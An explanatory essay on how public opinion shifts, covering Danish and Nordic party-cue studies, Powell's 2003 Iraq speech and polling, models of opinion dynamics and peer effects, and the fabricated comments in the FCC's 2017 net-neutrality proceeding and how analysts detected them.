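Voters for the Social Liberals, a centrist party, complicate the first result. The party had long wanted shorter benefits, so these voters received no new cue, yet their support rose by 12 points in the same weeks. The rise was not statistically significant, and Slothuus and colleagues see it as consistent with party influence, since the party backed the government's proposal. But if it was real, the general argument about deficits may have moved some voters in the center and on the right, and voters on the left would be a poor guide to what the others would have done without the reversal. The evidence on early retirement is stronger on this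 point but weaker on timing. Social Liberal support fell slightly while the governing parties' voters moved 17 points, but seven months passed between the two rounds, and support had already risen from 59 to 67 percent before the first round.

Welfare cuts also suit right-wing voters, who may be easier to lead toward cuts than away from them. When the Social Democrats took office in late 2011, they had to carry out the early-retirement reform they had opposed, and they presented it with regret. Support among voters on the left rose only from 24 to 30 percent, just short of statistical significance. As a counterexample, Slothuus and colleagues point to 2005, when a new Social Democratic leader proposed trimming early retirement. There was no economic crisis and the idea went against the party's traditions, but Social Democratic voters moved about as far as Liberal and Conservative voters did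 later.

The people who stayed in the panel were somewhat better informed about politics than average, which probably made them more likely to hear what their party had said. A telephone survey the researchers ran alongside the panel suggested that this difference did not distort the results much.

### Why party support must be measured first

The table sorts people by the party they supported in February 2010, before either reversal. Sorting them by their current party could have produced a similar pattern even if nobody had changed their mind.

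Suppose a party has 100 supporters, of whom 60 favor a cut and 40 oppose it. The party comes out for the cut, and 20 of the opponents leave. Now 60 of its 80 supporters, or 75 percent, favor the cut. A pollster who interviews a new sample each time will find that support for the cut within the party has risen 15 points, about the size of the Danish effect. If the 20 dissenters join a rival party where 10 of 100 supporters favored the cut, support there falls from 10 percent to 8, which looks like a backlash. Twenty people have changed parties and nobody has changed their mind about the cut, but the public seems to have followed its leaders and polarized. A panel that records which party people support beforehand keeps the dissenters in their original group, where support for the cut is still 60 percent.

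Most polls that report opinion by party use a new sample each time and group people by the party they currently support, so they are open to this error. Examples include Gallup's figures on Republicans' views of gay relationships and polls that show supporters of the American parties moving apart on AI.

### Who hears a message, and who accepts it

The political scientist John Zaller proposed an influential explanation of why a message moves some people and not others in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). To change someone's opinion, a message must reach her, and she must then accept it:

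chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received.

People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at recognizing and rejecting the ones that conflict with their values. Suppose an attentive voter has a 90 percent chance of hearing a message from the other side and a 5 percent chance of accepting it if she does. For a voter who pays some attention, the chances are 50 and 30 percent, and for one who pays hardly any, they are 10 and 60 percent. Their chances of changing their minds are then 4.5, 15 and 6 percent, so the voter who pays some attention is the easiest to persuade. When the message comes from a voter's own party, she has less reason to resist it, and attention mostly makes her more likely to receive it.

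In Zaller's account, people accept many considerations over time, some of them contradictory, and answer survey questions from whichever ones come to mind rather than from a finished opinion. A Danish Liberal might have believed both that long benefits discourage work and that people who lose their jobs deserve security. After weeks of hearing her party make the first point, she would be more likely to think of it when an interviewer called.

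The Danish parties might instead have been following their voters, as the German Christian Democrats partly did after Fukushima. This is unlikely in the first case, because support for shorter benefits was flat before the reversal. Gabriel Lenz studied the direction of influence more generally in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). In the American presidential campaign of 2000, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. If support for this idea became more closely linked to support for Bush between two polls, some people may have chosen him for his policy, or his supporters may have adopted it, and the two polls would not be enough to tell which had happened.

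Lenz looked for panel surveys with three rounds, where an issue became prominent between the second and the third. The first round recorded people's views before the campaign could change them. If voters choose leaders by policy, those early views should predict support for the candidate better in the third round than in the second. If voters follow leaders, early support for the candidate should predict who later adopts the candidate's policy. Lenz found little evidence that voters chose leaders by policy, and much more that they followed leaders, across a range of elections and issues. Voters did judge leaders on their performance, such as how the economy had done.

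### Evidence that parties have limits

If party loyalty closed people's minds, an argument against their leader's position should have less effect once they know that position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this on 24 policy issues with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. On each issue, a participant saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. In an example from MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, some Trump voters read that, according to a Senate report, waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some also learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding.

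Suppose, using invented numbers, that Trump voters who see neither message rate their support for waterboarding at 60 out of 100. The cue alone raises this to 68, and the argument alone lowers it to 56. People who saw both would stay at 68 if the cue blocked the argument, or end up at 64 if they gave each its usual weight. The results fit the second pattern. Cues often moved people more than arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well when a cue contradicted them as when none did. Brailey and Kelly reanalyzed the study in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed its results.

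The experiment presented the leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that friendly media would add, and everyone read messages that many would never otherwise have seen. It shows that partisans can respond to the other side's case, but not how often they hear it. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* found more resistance in settings where political debate was hostile. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023) cites other experiments in which cues had limited effects, including one where conflicting signals from within a party weakened those effects.

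A study in Finland mostly supports the Danish result. In December 2020 the center-left government ended the "retirement tube", which had let older workers who lost their jobs draw earnings-related benefits until pension age. In the same month parliament raised the school-leaving age from 16 to 18, which the government's voters already liked. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025), in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, interviewed the same people three months before and two months after these changes. Support for ending the retirement tube rose by 0.4 points on a four-point scale among the government's voters and by 0.1 among the opposition's. The two groups moved apart by almost as much on schooling. Support for the welfare cut rose as much among the government's left-wing supporters as among its centrist ones.

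Nemčok and colleagues had only two rounds of survey data, so they could not check whether the groups' views were already diverging before the first. The second questionnaire also told people that parliament had recently approved the reforms. Some respondents might not have known this, so the study may overstate how much the news had moved voters outside the survey. The analysis also left out anyone who had changed parties, and some of them may have left because they would not follow their party on the reforms. But only 30 people switched from government to opposition parties, and 15 the other way.

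The strongest evidence that voters don't automatically follow their party comes from Norway. Nordø (2020), in *Do Voters Follow?*, tracked opinion on a ban on street begging from before the government proposed one until after the plan had failed. The Center Party had wanted a national ban since 2009. In January 2015 the government proposed one that would also have punished people who helped beggars. After two weeks of furious public argument, the Center Party withdrew its support.

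Five weeks later, support for a ban among Center Party voters had fallen by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A researcher who had interviewed only those voters would probably have attributed the drop to the party's reversal. But support also fell by 7 points among voters of the two governing parties, which still wanted the ban. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The Center Party group was small, and the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 9 points, but not the 15 points found in Denmark.

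Over the whole 16 months, support fell by 11 points among voters of the parties that proposed the ban and by 16 points among everyone else. Nordø attributes the extra movement among opposition voters to party cues, and compares the decline both groups shared to the parallel movement that Page and Shapiro found in the United States. People who started with different views seem to have reacted to the same debate. In Denmark, Løkke Rasmussen's reversal surprised the public and came before the argument, whereas Norway's Center Party reversed its position after the argument had begun, when many of its voters may already have been turning against the ban.

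### Shortcut or loyalty

Researchers who agree that voters follow parties disagree about why. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters use a party's position as a shortcut to information. Someone who knows that a conservative party backs a bill can infer roughly what the bill will do without reading it. *The American Voter*, a 1960 study, argued that people are emotionally attached to parties and see politics through a "perceptual screen" that favors their own side.

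The main Danish result is consistent with both learning from a party and loyalty to it. Suppose a Liberal voter is 40 percent sure that shorter benefits would get people back to work, and thinks her party is twice as likely to propose them if they work than if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the proposal should make her 57 percent sure, which may be enough to turn her from an opponent into a supporter. A Social Democrat who thinks the Liberals would propose cuts whether or not they worked learns nothing from the proposal, so he doesn't change his mind. Loyalty alone would produce the same pattern.

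The theories differ more on which voters should follow their party. If party cues make up for missing knowledge, the least informed voters should follow most, and if following expresses loyalty, the most attached should. In Denmark, Slothuus and Bisgaard found only a few small differences among a party's supporters, which does not favor either theory. In Finland, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2023), in *Putting partisan influence into political context*, found that the pattern depended on the policy. Strong partisans moved most on the unpopular cut, while weak partisans moved most on the popular school reform, perhaps because the weak partisans had not known their party's position until it acted. Workers aged 55 to 63, who stood to lose from the end of the retirement tube, increased their support for it as much as everyone else. Loyalty would predict this, though these workers may also have trusted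 the party's judgment that the change was necessary.

Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested the shortcut theory in two large experiments. They found that giving people policy details weakens the effect of party cues, but getting them to think harder does not. The theory predicts the first result, since people who know what a bill does have less need of a shortcut. But the NOMIS Foundation notes that some participants may have used the details as a new signal of what people like them are supposed to think. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka, in *Understanding Partisan Cue Receptivity*, found mixed support for the idea that cues work best on people who both identify strongly with a party and have the mental resources to defend it. They conclude that people follow cues more often to express an identity than to compensate for limited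 ability.

Cues from the rival party provide another test, because a voter driven only by loyalty should ignore or oppose them, while one looking for information might learn from them. Fowler and Howell, in *Updating amidst Disagreement*, found that partisans who know their own party's position also take the other party's into account, at least when they can answer on a continuous scale instead of choosing for or against. Results from the COVID-19 pandemic were less encouraging. In experiments designed with American health authorities, *Endorsements vs. information* found that endorsements from partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and that Trump's polarized the two sides. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often increased willingness and rarely polarized people.

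Slothuus thinks the Danish parties mostly informed their voters, according to Aarhus BSS, though he warns that parties can also manipulate people. The timing of the first reversal makes his reading harder to accept. A voter who trusted the government's judgment on May 19, when its savings package left unemployment benefits alone, had to trust the opposite judgment on May 25, after the government had negotiated with another party. It is hard to see what the government could have learned about unemployment in six days. Voters may have heard good arguments for the cut afterward, or decided that the earlier denials had been tactical. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask people for their reasons as well as their positions. Those reasons matter in deciding how much weight to give such an opinion.

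## American support for invading Iraq: one shift with several explanations

Unlike the Danish parties, which gave their voters a new position with little new evidence, Secretary of State Colin Powell offered the American public both at once. On February 5, 2003, he told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons from UN inspectors and sheltering associates of al-Qaeda, the group that had attacked the United States on September 11, 2001. Support for an invasion rose over the next few days. The war began on March 19, and American forces never found the stockpiles Powell had described.

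People who came to support the war after the speech may have weighed the evidence or trusted Powell's word. Shortly before the speech, 63 percent of Americans told Gallup (2003) that they trusted Powell more than President George W. Bush on Iraq policy, while 24 percent trusted Bush more. Others may have been swayed by friends who told them about the speech. Since Powell's central claims were false, manipulation could also explain the rise in support.

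### A small rise and a long decline

The table combines polls from *Public Rallying Around Bush's Call for War* (Moore, 2003) with Gallup polling from later that month. Bush gave his State of the Union address between the first and second polls, and Powell spoke between the second and third.

| Interviews in 2003 | Favor invading (%) | Favor it even without a new UN vote (%) | Certain Iraq has biological or chemical weapons (%) | Certain Iraq has ties to al-Qaeda (%) |
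|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 23–25 | 52 | – | – | – |
| Jan. 31–Feb. 2 | 58 | 33 | 50 | 39 |
| Feb. 7–9 | 63 | 39 | 56 | 39 |
| Feb. 17–19 | 59 | 30 | – | – |

The two speeches may not explain all of the 11-point rise, which started from 52 percent, Gallup's lowest figure since early 2001. Support had averaged about 56 percent from September to mid-January. Measured from that average, it rose 7 points and lost 4 of them within ten days. The 5-point rise across Powell's speech is barely larger than the margin of error on the difference between two such polls, which is a little over 4 points. Other news that week could also have affected support, since the government raised the national terrorism alert to its second-highest level on February 7, the day Gallup began interviewing.

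CBS News' *Poll* (2003) avoids that problem because its interviews took place on February 5 and 6. On the day of the speech, 48 percent of respondents said the administration had shown enough evidence to justify military action, and the next day 56 percent did. If half of the 831 respondents answered on each day, the margin of error on that 8-point rise is about 7 points. The people who were home on Thursday may also have differed from those who were home on Wednesday. Among people who had heard a lot about the speech, 69 percent thought the evidence was sufficient, but supporters of the war may have paid more attention to it.

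The separate questions about Iraq are more informative. Before and after the speech, 94 percent thought it at least likely that Iraq had biological or chemical weapons, so the speech could only move people from "likely" to "certain". Powell argued both that Iraq had these weapons and that it had ties to al-Qaeda, but certainty rose 6 points on the weapons and did not change on the ties. If people had been accepting whatever Powell said, or reacting to the terrorism alert, both figures should have risen. This suggests that some people were judging the evidence, though in samples of this size a 6-point change is barely more than chance could explain.

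Support for using force reached 74 percent in May 2003, after Baghdad fell, according to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public* (2023). In ABC News and Washington Post polls reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process*, 81 percent thought going to war was the right thing in April 2003, and 52 percent did a year later. By March 2023, 36 percent said the United States had been right to invade, according to Air Force Times' *Polls show support for Iraq war drop in 20 years post invasion* (2023).

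### Error or manipulation

Many investigations found no factual basis for the claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and close ties to al-Qaeda. Pew notes that people still debate whether flawed intelligence misled the administration or the administration deliberately misled the public. Drafts, memos and intelligence reports could settle this by showing what officials knew when they spoke, but opinion data cannot.

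Whether a false claim was an error or manipulation may depend on which speaker is being judged. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the mobile weapons laboratories that Powell described to the UN Security Council. If Powell believed the story, he made an error, but the defector still manipulated the public through him. Powell acknowledged in 2005 that his speech had relied on flawed intelligence.

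Officials can also deceive people about how strong the evidence is. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An official who thinks something is probably true but calls it certain is hiding his doubts, even if he turns out to be right. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that officials' statements about a nuclear program had generally matched the intelligence agencies' estimates but had left out substantial disagreements among the agencies. It also found that the intelligence did not support suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Several Republican members dissented from the report. If its findings are right, the suggestions of a partnership are harder to excuse as an error, because officials were not repeating a mistake the agencies had made.

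A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Bush never publicly blamed Iraq for the September 11 attacks, but Gershkoff and Kushner argue that the wording of his speeches "almost compelled listeners to infer a connection." In October 2002, 66 percent of Americans told Pew that the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, had helped the attackers, and 57 percent still said so in February 2003. Some of them probably had a weaker link in mind. That same month, Kull, Ramsay and colleagues (2003), in *Misperceptions, the Media and the Iraq War*, asked people to choose among four descriptions of Iraq's relationship with al-Qaeda, and only 20 percent chose direct involvement in the attacks.

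Even if Powell's speech was manipulation, deceit may not explain the whole 5-point rise, because nobody knows how the public would have responded if he had argued for war and described the doubts honestly.

### Models of people influencing one another

Many Americans learned about Powell's speech from someone else. A woman who missed it might hear about it from her brother, and her opinion might then affect her colleagues' opinions. Models of opinion dynamics describe this process with equations. They track people's views, usually on a scale from 0 (certainly against) to 1 (certainly in favor), whereas threshold models like Granovetter's track what people do in public.

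In the simplest one, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her view with a weighted average of her own view and those of the people she listens to:

new views = W × current views,

where W is a table of weights and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose Ann starts at 0 and Ben at 1. Ann gives her own view a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, while Ben gives his own 0.6 and Ann's 0.4. After one round Ann is at 0.2 and Ben at 0.6. After two they are at 0.28 and 0.44, and they eventually meet at 0.33. The meeting point is closer to Ann's starting view because she is harder to move.

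*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which adapts these models to study AI assistants, notes that DeGroot averaging produces complete agreement as long as the network is reasonably well connected. This is its main weakness. In the model, if one leader never changes her position, everyone who listens to her, directly or through others, ends up agreeing with her completely. Powell did not waver that February, yet a third of the country still opposed the war.

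Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen addressed this in 1990 by letting people stay partly attached to their starting views:

next view = a × (weighted average of current views) + (1 − a) × starting view.

The number a is a person's susceptibility to influence. At a = 1 the model is DeGroot's, and at a = 0 the person never changes their opinion. When a is between 0 and 1, people's views usually end up closer together than they started, but some disagreement remains.

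Bounded-confidence models explain disagreement differently, by assuming that people ignore anyone whose view is too far from their own. Suppose five people hold views at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and in each round everyone adopts the average of their own view and any others within 0.25 of it. After one round, three people are at 0.2 and two are at 0.85, and the groups are too far apart to influence each other. With a limit of 0.65 instead, all five would agree on about 0.45 after two rounds. This could help explain why Powell was such a good messenger. Among opponents of the war, 39 percent told Pew that he had clearly explained the case for using force, about twice as many as said so of Bush. They may have seen Powell's position as closer to their own, but they may also just have thought he was more honest.

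### Two mechanisms with the same result

Imagine a leader fixed at 1.0 and two followers who start at 0.2. In each round, the followers give half their weight to their starting view, a quarter to the leader and a quarter to each other. Since the followers are identical, they settle at the same view, x, where

x = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.25 × x.

This gives 0.75x = 0.35, so x = 0.467.

In a second case, two followers never talk to each other and don't care what any leader thinks. Both start at 0.2 and read a public report that supports the war at 1.0. They give the report one-third of their weight and their starting view two-thirds, so they end up at 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 1.0, which is also 0.467. A pollster who measured opinion before and after would get the same figures in both cases, even though the followers responded to a leader and each other in the first and to a report in the second.

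More frequent polls might help, but they could still fail to distinguish the followers who talk from the readers if the readers see the report on different days. The followers who talk move from 0.2 to 0.40, then to 0.45 and 0.4625, whereas each reader goes straight from 0.2 to 0.467. If three-quarters of a large group of readers see the report on the first day, and three-quarters of the rest see it on the second, their average also goes from 0.2 to 0.40 and then to 0.45. The pollster would then have to follow individuals. On the first day, all the talkers would be at 0.40, while the readers would be split between 0.2 and 0.467.

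An experiment could separate the mechanisms more reliably. Suppose a researcher randomly keeps one of the two talkers from hearing the leader, and that follower shifts the quarter of her weight she would have given the leader to her own starting view. She still rises to 0.253 because she talks to the other follower, who reaches 0.413. Without conversation, a person who had not seen the report would stay at 0.2. However, the gap between the two talkers is only 0.16, while the leader would move each of them by 0.267 if both heard the message. When people influence one another, comparing those who got a message with those who did not can understate the message's effect on a whole country.

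Researchers could have separated the effect of Powell's authority from that of his evidence by randomly varying each, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand did with leaders' positions and opposing arguments.

### Friends who agree

Without an experiment, analysts often can't tell whether people take their views from those around them, even when the views move together. The economist Charles Manski showed why in 1993. A group's average view is made up of its members' views, so the two move together whether or not anyone influences anyone else. Manski compared this to watching a person and their reflection in a mirror, and called it the reflection problem.

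Members of a group may agree because they respond to one another's views, because they respond to one another's circumstances, or because they are alike and hear the same news. Take support for the war in a number of towns, and let x be 1 for veterans and 0 for everyone else. Suppose

a person's support = constant + β × town's average support + γ × town's share of veterans + δ × x.

Here β is the influence of neighbors' opinions, and γ is the influence of living near veterans, whatever they think of the war. Averaging this equation over a town shows that average support depends only on the share of veterans. Substituting that back into the equation gives

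a person's support = new constant + [(γ + βδ) / (1 − β)] × town's share of veterans + δ × x.

Survey data can reveal δ and the number in square brackets, but not β and γ separately. Suppose δ and the bracketed number are both 0.2. Those values fit a town where neighbors' opinions matter a great deal (β = 0.5, γ = 0) just as well as one where they do not matter at all (β = 0, γ = 0.2).

Detailed records of who talks to whom can get around this. If Ann talks to Ben, and Ben talks to Carla, but Ann and Carla have never met, Carla's military service can affect Ann only through Ben. *Identification of Peer Effects through Social Networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) shows when such gaps in a network are enough to separate the effects. Its basic method assumes that people did not choose their friends for unmeasured reasons that also affect their opinions.

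People often choose friends who are like them. Suppose Ann and Ben became friends partly because both distrust the government. When soldiers fail to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, Ben turns against the war in June and Ann does in July. Ben may have persuaded her, or both may have drawn the same conclusion from the same news. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) proves that when a hidden trait shapes both friendships and later behavior, even a complete record of the network and everyone's past behavior is generally not enough to separate influence from similarity.

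Some researchers had tested for influence by looking at one-sided friendships, where Ann names Ben as a friend but Ben does not name Ann. If Ben's behavior predicted Ann's better than hers predicted his, the researchers took this as a sign of influence. Shalizi and Thomas undermined this popular test by showing that the same asymmetry can appear when nobody influences anybody. An analyst who cannot run an experiment has to measure the shared trait, such as trust in government, or settle for a range of possible effects.

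### Linked beliefs about Iraq

Powell argued for the war indirectly. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, read his speech as a chain of three statements: Saddam Hussein has a stockpile of weapons of mass destruction; the weapons are a real and present danger; and a preemptive invasion would be a just war. Someone who accepts Powell's logic and becomes sure of the first statement will also become sure of the other two.

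To model this, they extended the Friedkin–Johnsen equation to several statements at once:

X(k + 1) = A W X(k) Cᵀ + (I − A) X(0).

X is a table of how certain each person is of each statement, and k counts the rounds. W holds the weights people give one another, and A their susceptibilities. The new element is C, which sets how far certainty about one statement depends on certainty about the others. (The T means that the rows and columns of C trade places, and I − A is each person's attachment to her starting views.)

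Suppose the people a woman listens to are, on average, 0.9 sure of the weapons, 0.5 sure of the danger and 0.1 sure that invasion would be just. If she is fully open to influence and sees no link between the statements, she adopts those three numbers. If she accepts Powell's logic, she sets all three to 0.9. When Friedkin and colleagues simulated a population with beliefs like these, people agreed that the weapons existed and that invading would be unjust, but adding the links led them to agree that all three statements were true. If a later event then proves the first statement false, certainty about all three collapses. The researchers use this to explain why the public turned against the war when no weapons were found.

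Small changes to the assumptions produce very different outcomes. When the researchers added a faction of skeptics who never changed their minds and were only 0.1 sure of each statement, everyone else eventually came to share their view. In another version, belief in the danger depended partly on whether people already thought an invasion would be just, which was the third statement. Belief in the danger settled near 0.74 when the first statement had a weight of 0.8 and the third 0.2, and near 0.26 when the weights were reversed.

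Friedkin and colleagues chose the starting beliefs and the network themselves, so their simulations show that linked beliefs could produce such a shift, but not that this happened. The real shift was also much smaller than the simulated one, because more than half of Americans already favored an invasion before Powell spoke, whereas the simulated public starts out almost certain that it would be unjust. And many people's support did not depend on the weapons. In polls from May to September 2003, Kull and colleagues found that 41 percent of those who did not believe American forces had found weapons still thought going to war was the best decision.

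### False beliefs and party cues

After the war began, Kull and colleagues asked people about three false claims: that American forces had found clear evidence that Saddam Hussein was working closely with al-Qaeda, that they had found weapons of mass destruction, and that most people in the world favored the war. Sixty percent of Americans believed at least one. Support for the war was 23 percent among people who believed none, 53 percent among those who believed one, 78 percent among those who believed two and 86 percent among those who believed all three.

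If false beliefs caused all of that difference, correcting them would have cut support in the sample from about 49 percent to 23. The real effect was probably smaller, because people who already supported the war had a motive to believe that it had uncovered something. Eighty percent of those who got most of their news from Fox held at least one of the false beliefs, compared with 23 percent of the audience for public broadcasting. Fox may have misinformed its viewers, or people inclined to believe such claims may have preferred Fox. The same difficulty arises in explaining why friends agree.

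Party loyalty seems to have mattered more than beliefs about weapons. Good Authority quotes political scientist Gary Jacobson's finding that Republicans who did not believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction supported the war more than Democrats who did. This pattern could not arise if everyone had reasoned about the war in the same way.

Adam Berinsky argues that party cues drive public opinion in wartime. According to Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, he found that most citizens know little about the basic facts of a war and rarely weigh its costs and benefits. After Pearl Harbor, leaders of both American parties backed the war effort, and so did the public, despite terrible losses. Republican leaders supported the Iraq war while Democratic leaders gave a mixed response, and the public divided along similar lines. By contrast, Bahador and Walker, in *Did the Iraq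 War Have a Body Bag Effect?*, analyzed more than 400 polls and found that the total number of American deaths explained the decline in support better than recent deaths did. But that total could only rise, so it would also correlate with anything else that grew over those years, including criticism from Democrats.

The months before the war are harder for Berinsky to explain. Few leading Democrats spoke out against the invasion, yet 40 percent of Democrats opposed it in February 2003. Berinsky argues that they opposed it because Bush supported it. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino instead attribute this opposition to foreign leaders, whose objections the American media reported widely. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* (2012) concludes that opinion in those months does not fit Zaller's model, in which people need cues from party leaders to judge a message. Feldman, Huddy and Marcus,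 in *Going to War in Iraq*, found that the administration's campaign failed to raise Republican support and that Democrats and independents moved against the war. Their findings fit the flat Gallup figures of late 2002 better than does the popular story that Bush steadily won the public over.

Leaders may also have been following the public. In January 2002, a few weeks before Bush began making his case, 73 percent of Americans favored military action to remove Saddam Hussein. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, calls Berinsky's evidence of leaders' influence some of the most persuasive available, but concedes that politicians choose their cues partly by guessing what voters will want. When they guess correctly, a cue will seem to have more influence than it does.

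### Fitting the models to real people

The 2003 polls are not enough to determine which of these accounts is right, because Gallup questioned a new sample each time and did not record who talked to whom. Researchers have since tested models of influence on better data. *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics* (2017) studied online participants during the 2016 presidential primaries and found that simple models could predict, to some extent, how beliefs changed. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) instead uses records of people's opinions to infer who influences whom. This method has to assume that each person listens to only a few others, because otherwise too many networks would fit the same records.

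The strongest tests control what people know. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) gave participants private clues to a puzzle and, over several rounds, let them see only certain other participants' guesses. Because the researchers designed the network, hidden similarities between friends could not confuse the results. They estimated that about 90 percent of the villagers they tested in India followed a version of DeGroot's averaging and 10 percent reasoned by Bayes' rule, while students in Mexico City split about evenly. But the puzzle had a right answer, and no party had taken a side on it. Galesic, Olsson and colleagues write in *Integrating social and cognitive aspects of belief dynamics* that researchers still lack a firm understanding of why some political beliefs spread faster than others outside the laboratory.

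## The 2017 net neutrality comments: fabricated public input

The Iraq polls at least recorded real people's answers. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about its plan to repeal the rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data the same. It received more than 22 million comments. After a state investigation, Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

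American agencies must consider the substance of public comments, but they do not treat them as votes. About 13 million comments favored keeping the net neutrality rules and 9 million favored repeal, according to *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a podcast from GAO, Congress's audit agency. The FCC still repealed the rules in December 2017.

### Who produced them

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, or about 50 cents per comment. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover."

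The campaign hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to recruit commenters with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Instead, they made up people's consent. One company claimed that its advertisements had recruited more than 1.5 million people, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database posted online and most of the others from an earlier campaign, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. Another company, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million fake comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Six companies agreed to pay a total of about $5 million. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but they criticized the campaign's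 organizers for ignoring warning signs.

Fake comments supporting net neutrality slightly outnumbered those opposing it. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of the supporting comments, and another 1.6 million came from a source that the investigators could not identify.

Sarah Reeves, who lives in Oregon, strongly supported net neutrality. On the FCC's website she found a comment opposing it under her own name and another under the name of her mother, who had died more than a year earlier, according to BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*. Anyone counting comments would have counted both women as opponents. The FCC received nearly 4 million comments in total when it had last consulted on net neutrality, in 2014. In 2017 it received more than twice that many against net neutrality alone, almost all of them from the industry's campaign. The apparent increase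 in opposition could therefore have happened without anyone changing their mind.

### Repeated text

The simplest way to find suspicious comments is to look for repeated wording. Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, compared 21.7 million comments for the Pew Research Center. They used cosine similarity, a score that runs from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for texts with the same contents. In a simplified version that counts words, and where no word appears twice in a text, it is

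similarity = shared words ÷ √(words in first text × words in second text).

"Keep the rules" and "please keep the rules" share three words, so their similarity score is 3 ÷ √(3 × 4) = 0.87. Hitlin and colleagues compared characters instead of words, and treated comments as the same if they scored at least 0.95. By that standard, only 6 percent of the comments were unique.

A computer program can get around this test by swapping in synonyms. One comment praised a policy that had "functioned supremely well for decades," while another praised a system that had "functioned fabulously smoothly for decades." A template with six blanks and four options for each can produce 4,096 different comments.

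The data scientist Jeff Kao found these disguised copies by grouping comments by meaning, as he describes in HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017). He first removed exact duplicates, which left just under 3 million texts. He then converted each text into a list of numbers based on the meanings of its words, so that similar texts had similar numbers, and used an algorithm to sort them into clusters. The largest pro-repeal cluster contained 1.3 million comments that came from the same template but were worded differently.

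Repetition alone does not prove fraud, because advocacy groups often write a letter for supporters to sign. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) notes that even a fill-in-the-blanks comment can be legitimate if a real person chose the words and signed it. Someone who signs a form letter has expressed a preference, just as if they had written their own, so the comment is not fabricated.

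### Times, accounts and addresses

Timing can be misleading in the same way. At 2:57:15 p.m. on July 19, the FCC received 475,482 comments in one second, almost all of them in favor of net neutrality. Hitlin and colleagues took such bursts as a sign of automation, though they said there was nothing inherently wrong with filing in bulk. Fight for the Future, the advocacy group behind the comments' text, replied in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that it had sent them as a single file, through an upload option that the FCC encouraged groups to use.

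The supposed signing times are more revealing. When Texas lawmakers received more than 17,000 suspicious letters about school funding in 2017, BuzzFeed News found that the senders were as likely to have signed at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m.

For the FCC comments, its reporters obtained records showing which account had uploaded each batch, then checked the email addresses against known data breaches. In a batch of 1.9 million comments from Media Bridge, a political consultancy, 94 percent of the addresses appeared in a single breach. No other large uploader's comments had more than a 50 percent overlap with that breach. Media Bridge denied any fraud and said that a high match rate was a sign of validity, since most Americans appear in breached databases. But that would be just as true of the people in the other batches. The reporters also found a commenter named Luke Skywalker, whose listed street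 address in Georgia exactly matched the stolen data.

Checking whether addresses are real can make fabricated comments look genuine. Emprata's *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*, an analysis by a data consultancy, found valid street addresses for 84 percent of a sample of comments supporting repeal and 68 percent of those opposing it. The pro-repeal comments looked more trustworthy partly because the lead generators had stolen real people's details, while many fake comments opposing repeal used invented ones.

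### Asking the people named

An investigator can also ask people whether they wrote the comments submitted under their names, as GAO did by email for samples of comments to ten agencies. Between 5 and 30 percent of the presumed commenters, depending on the agency, said they had not made the comment, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021). On net neutrality, 63 percent confirmed their comments, 24 percent denied making them and 13 percent could not remember.

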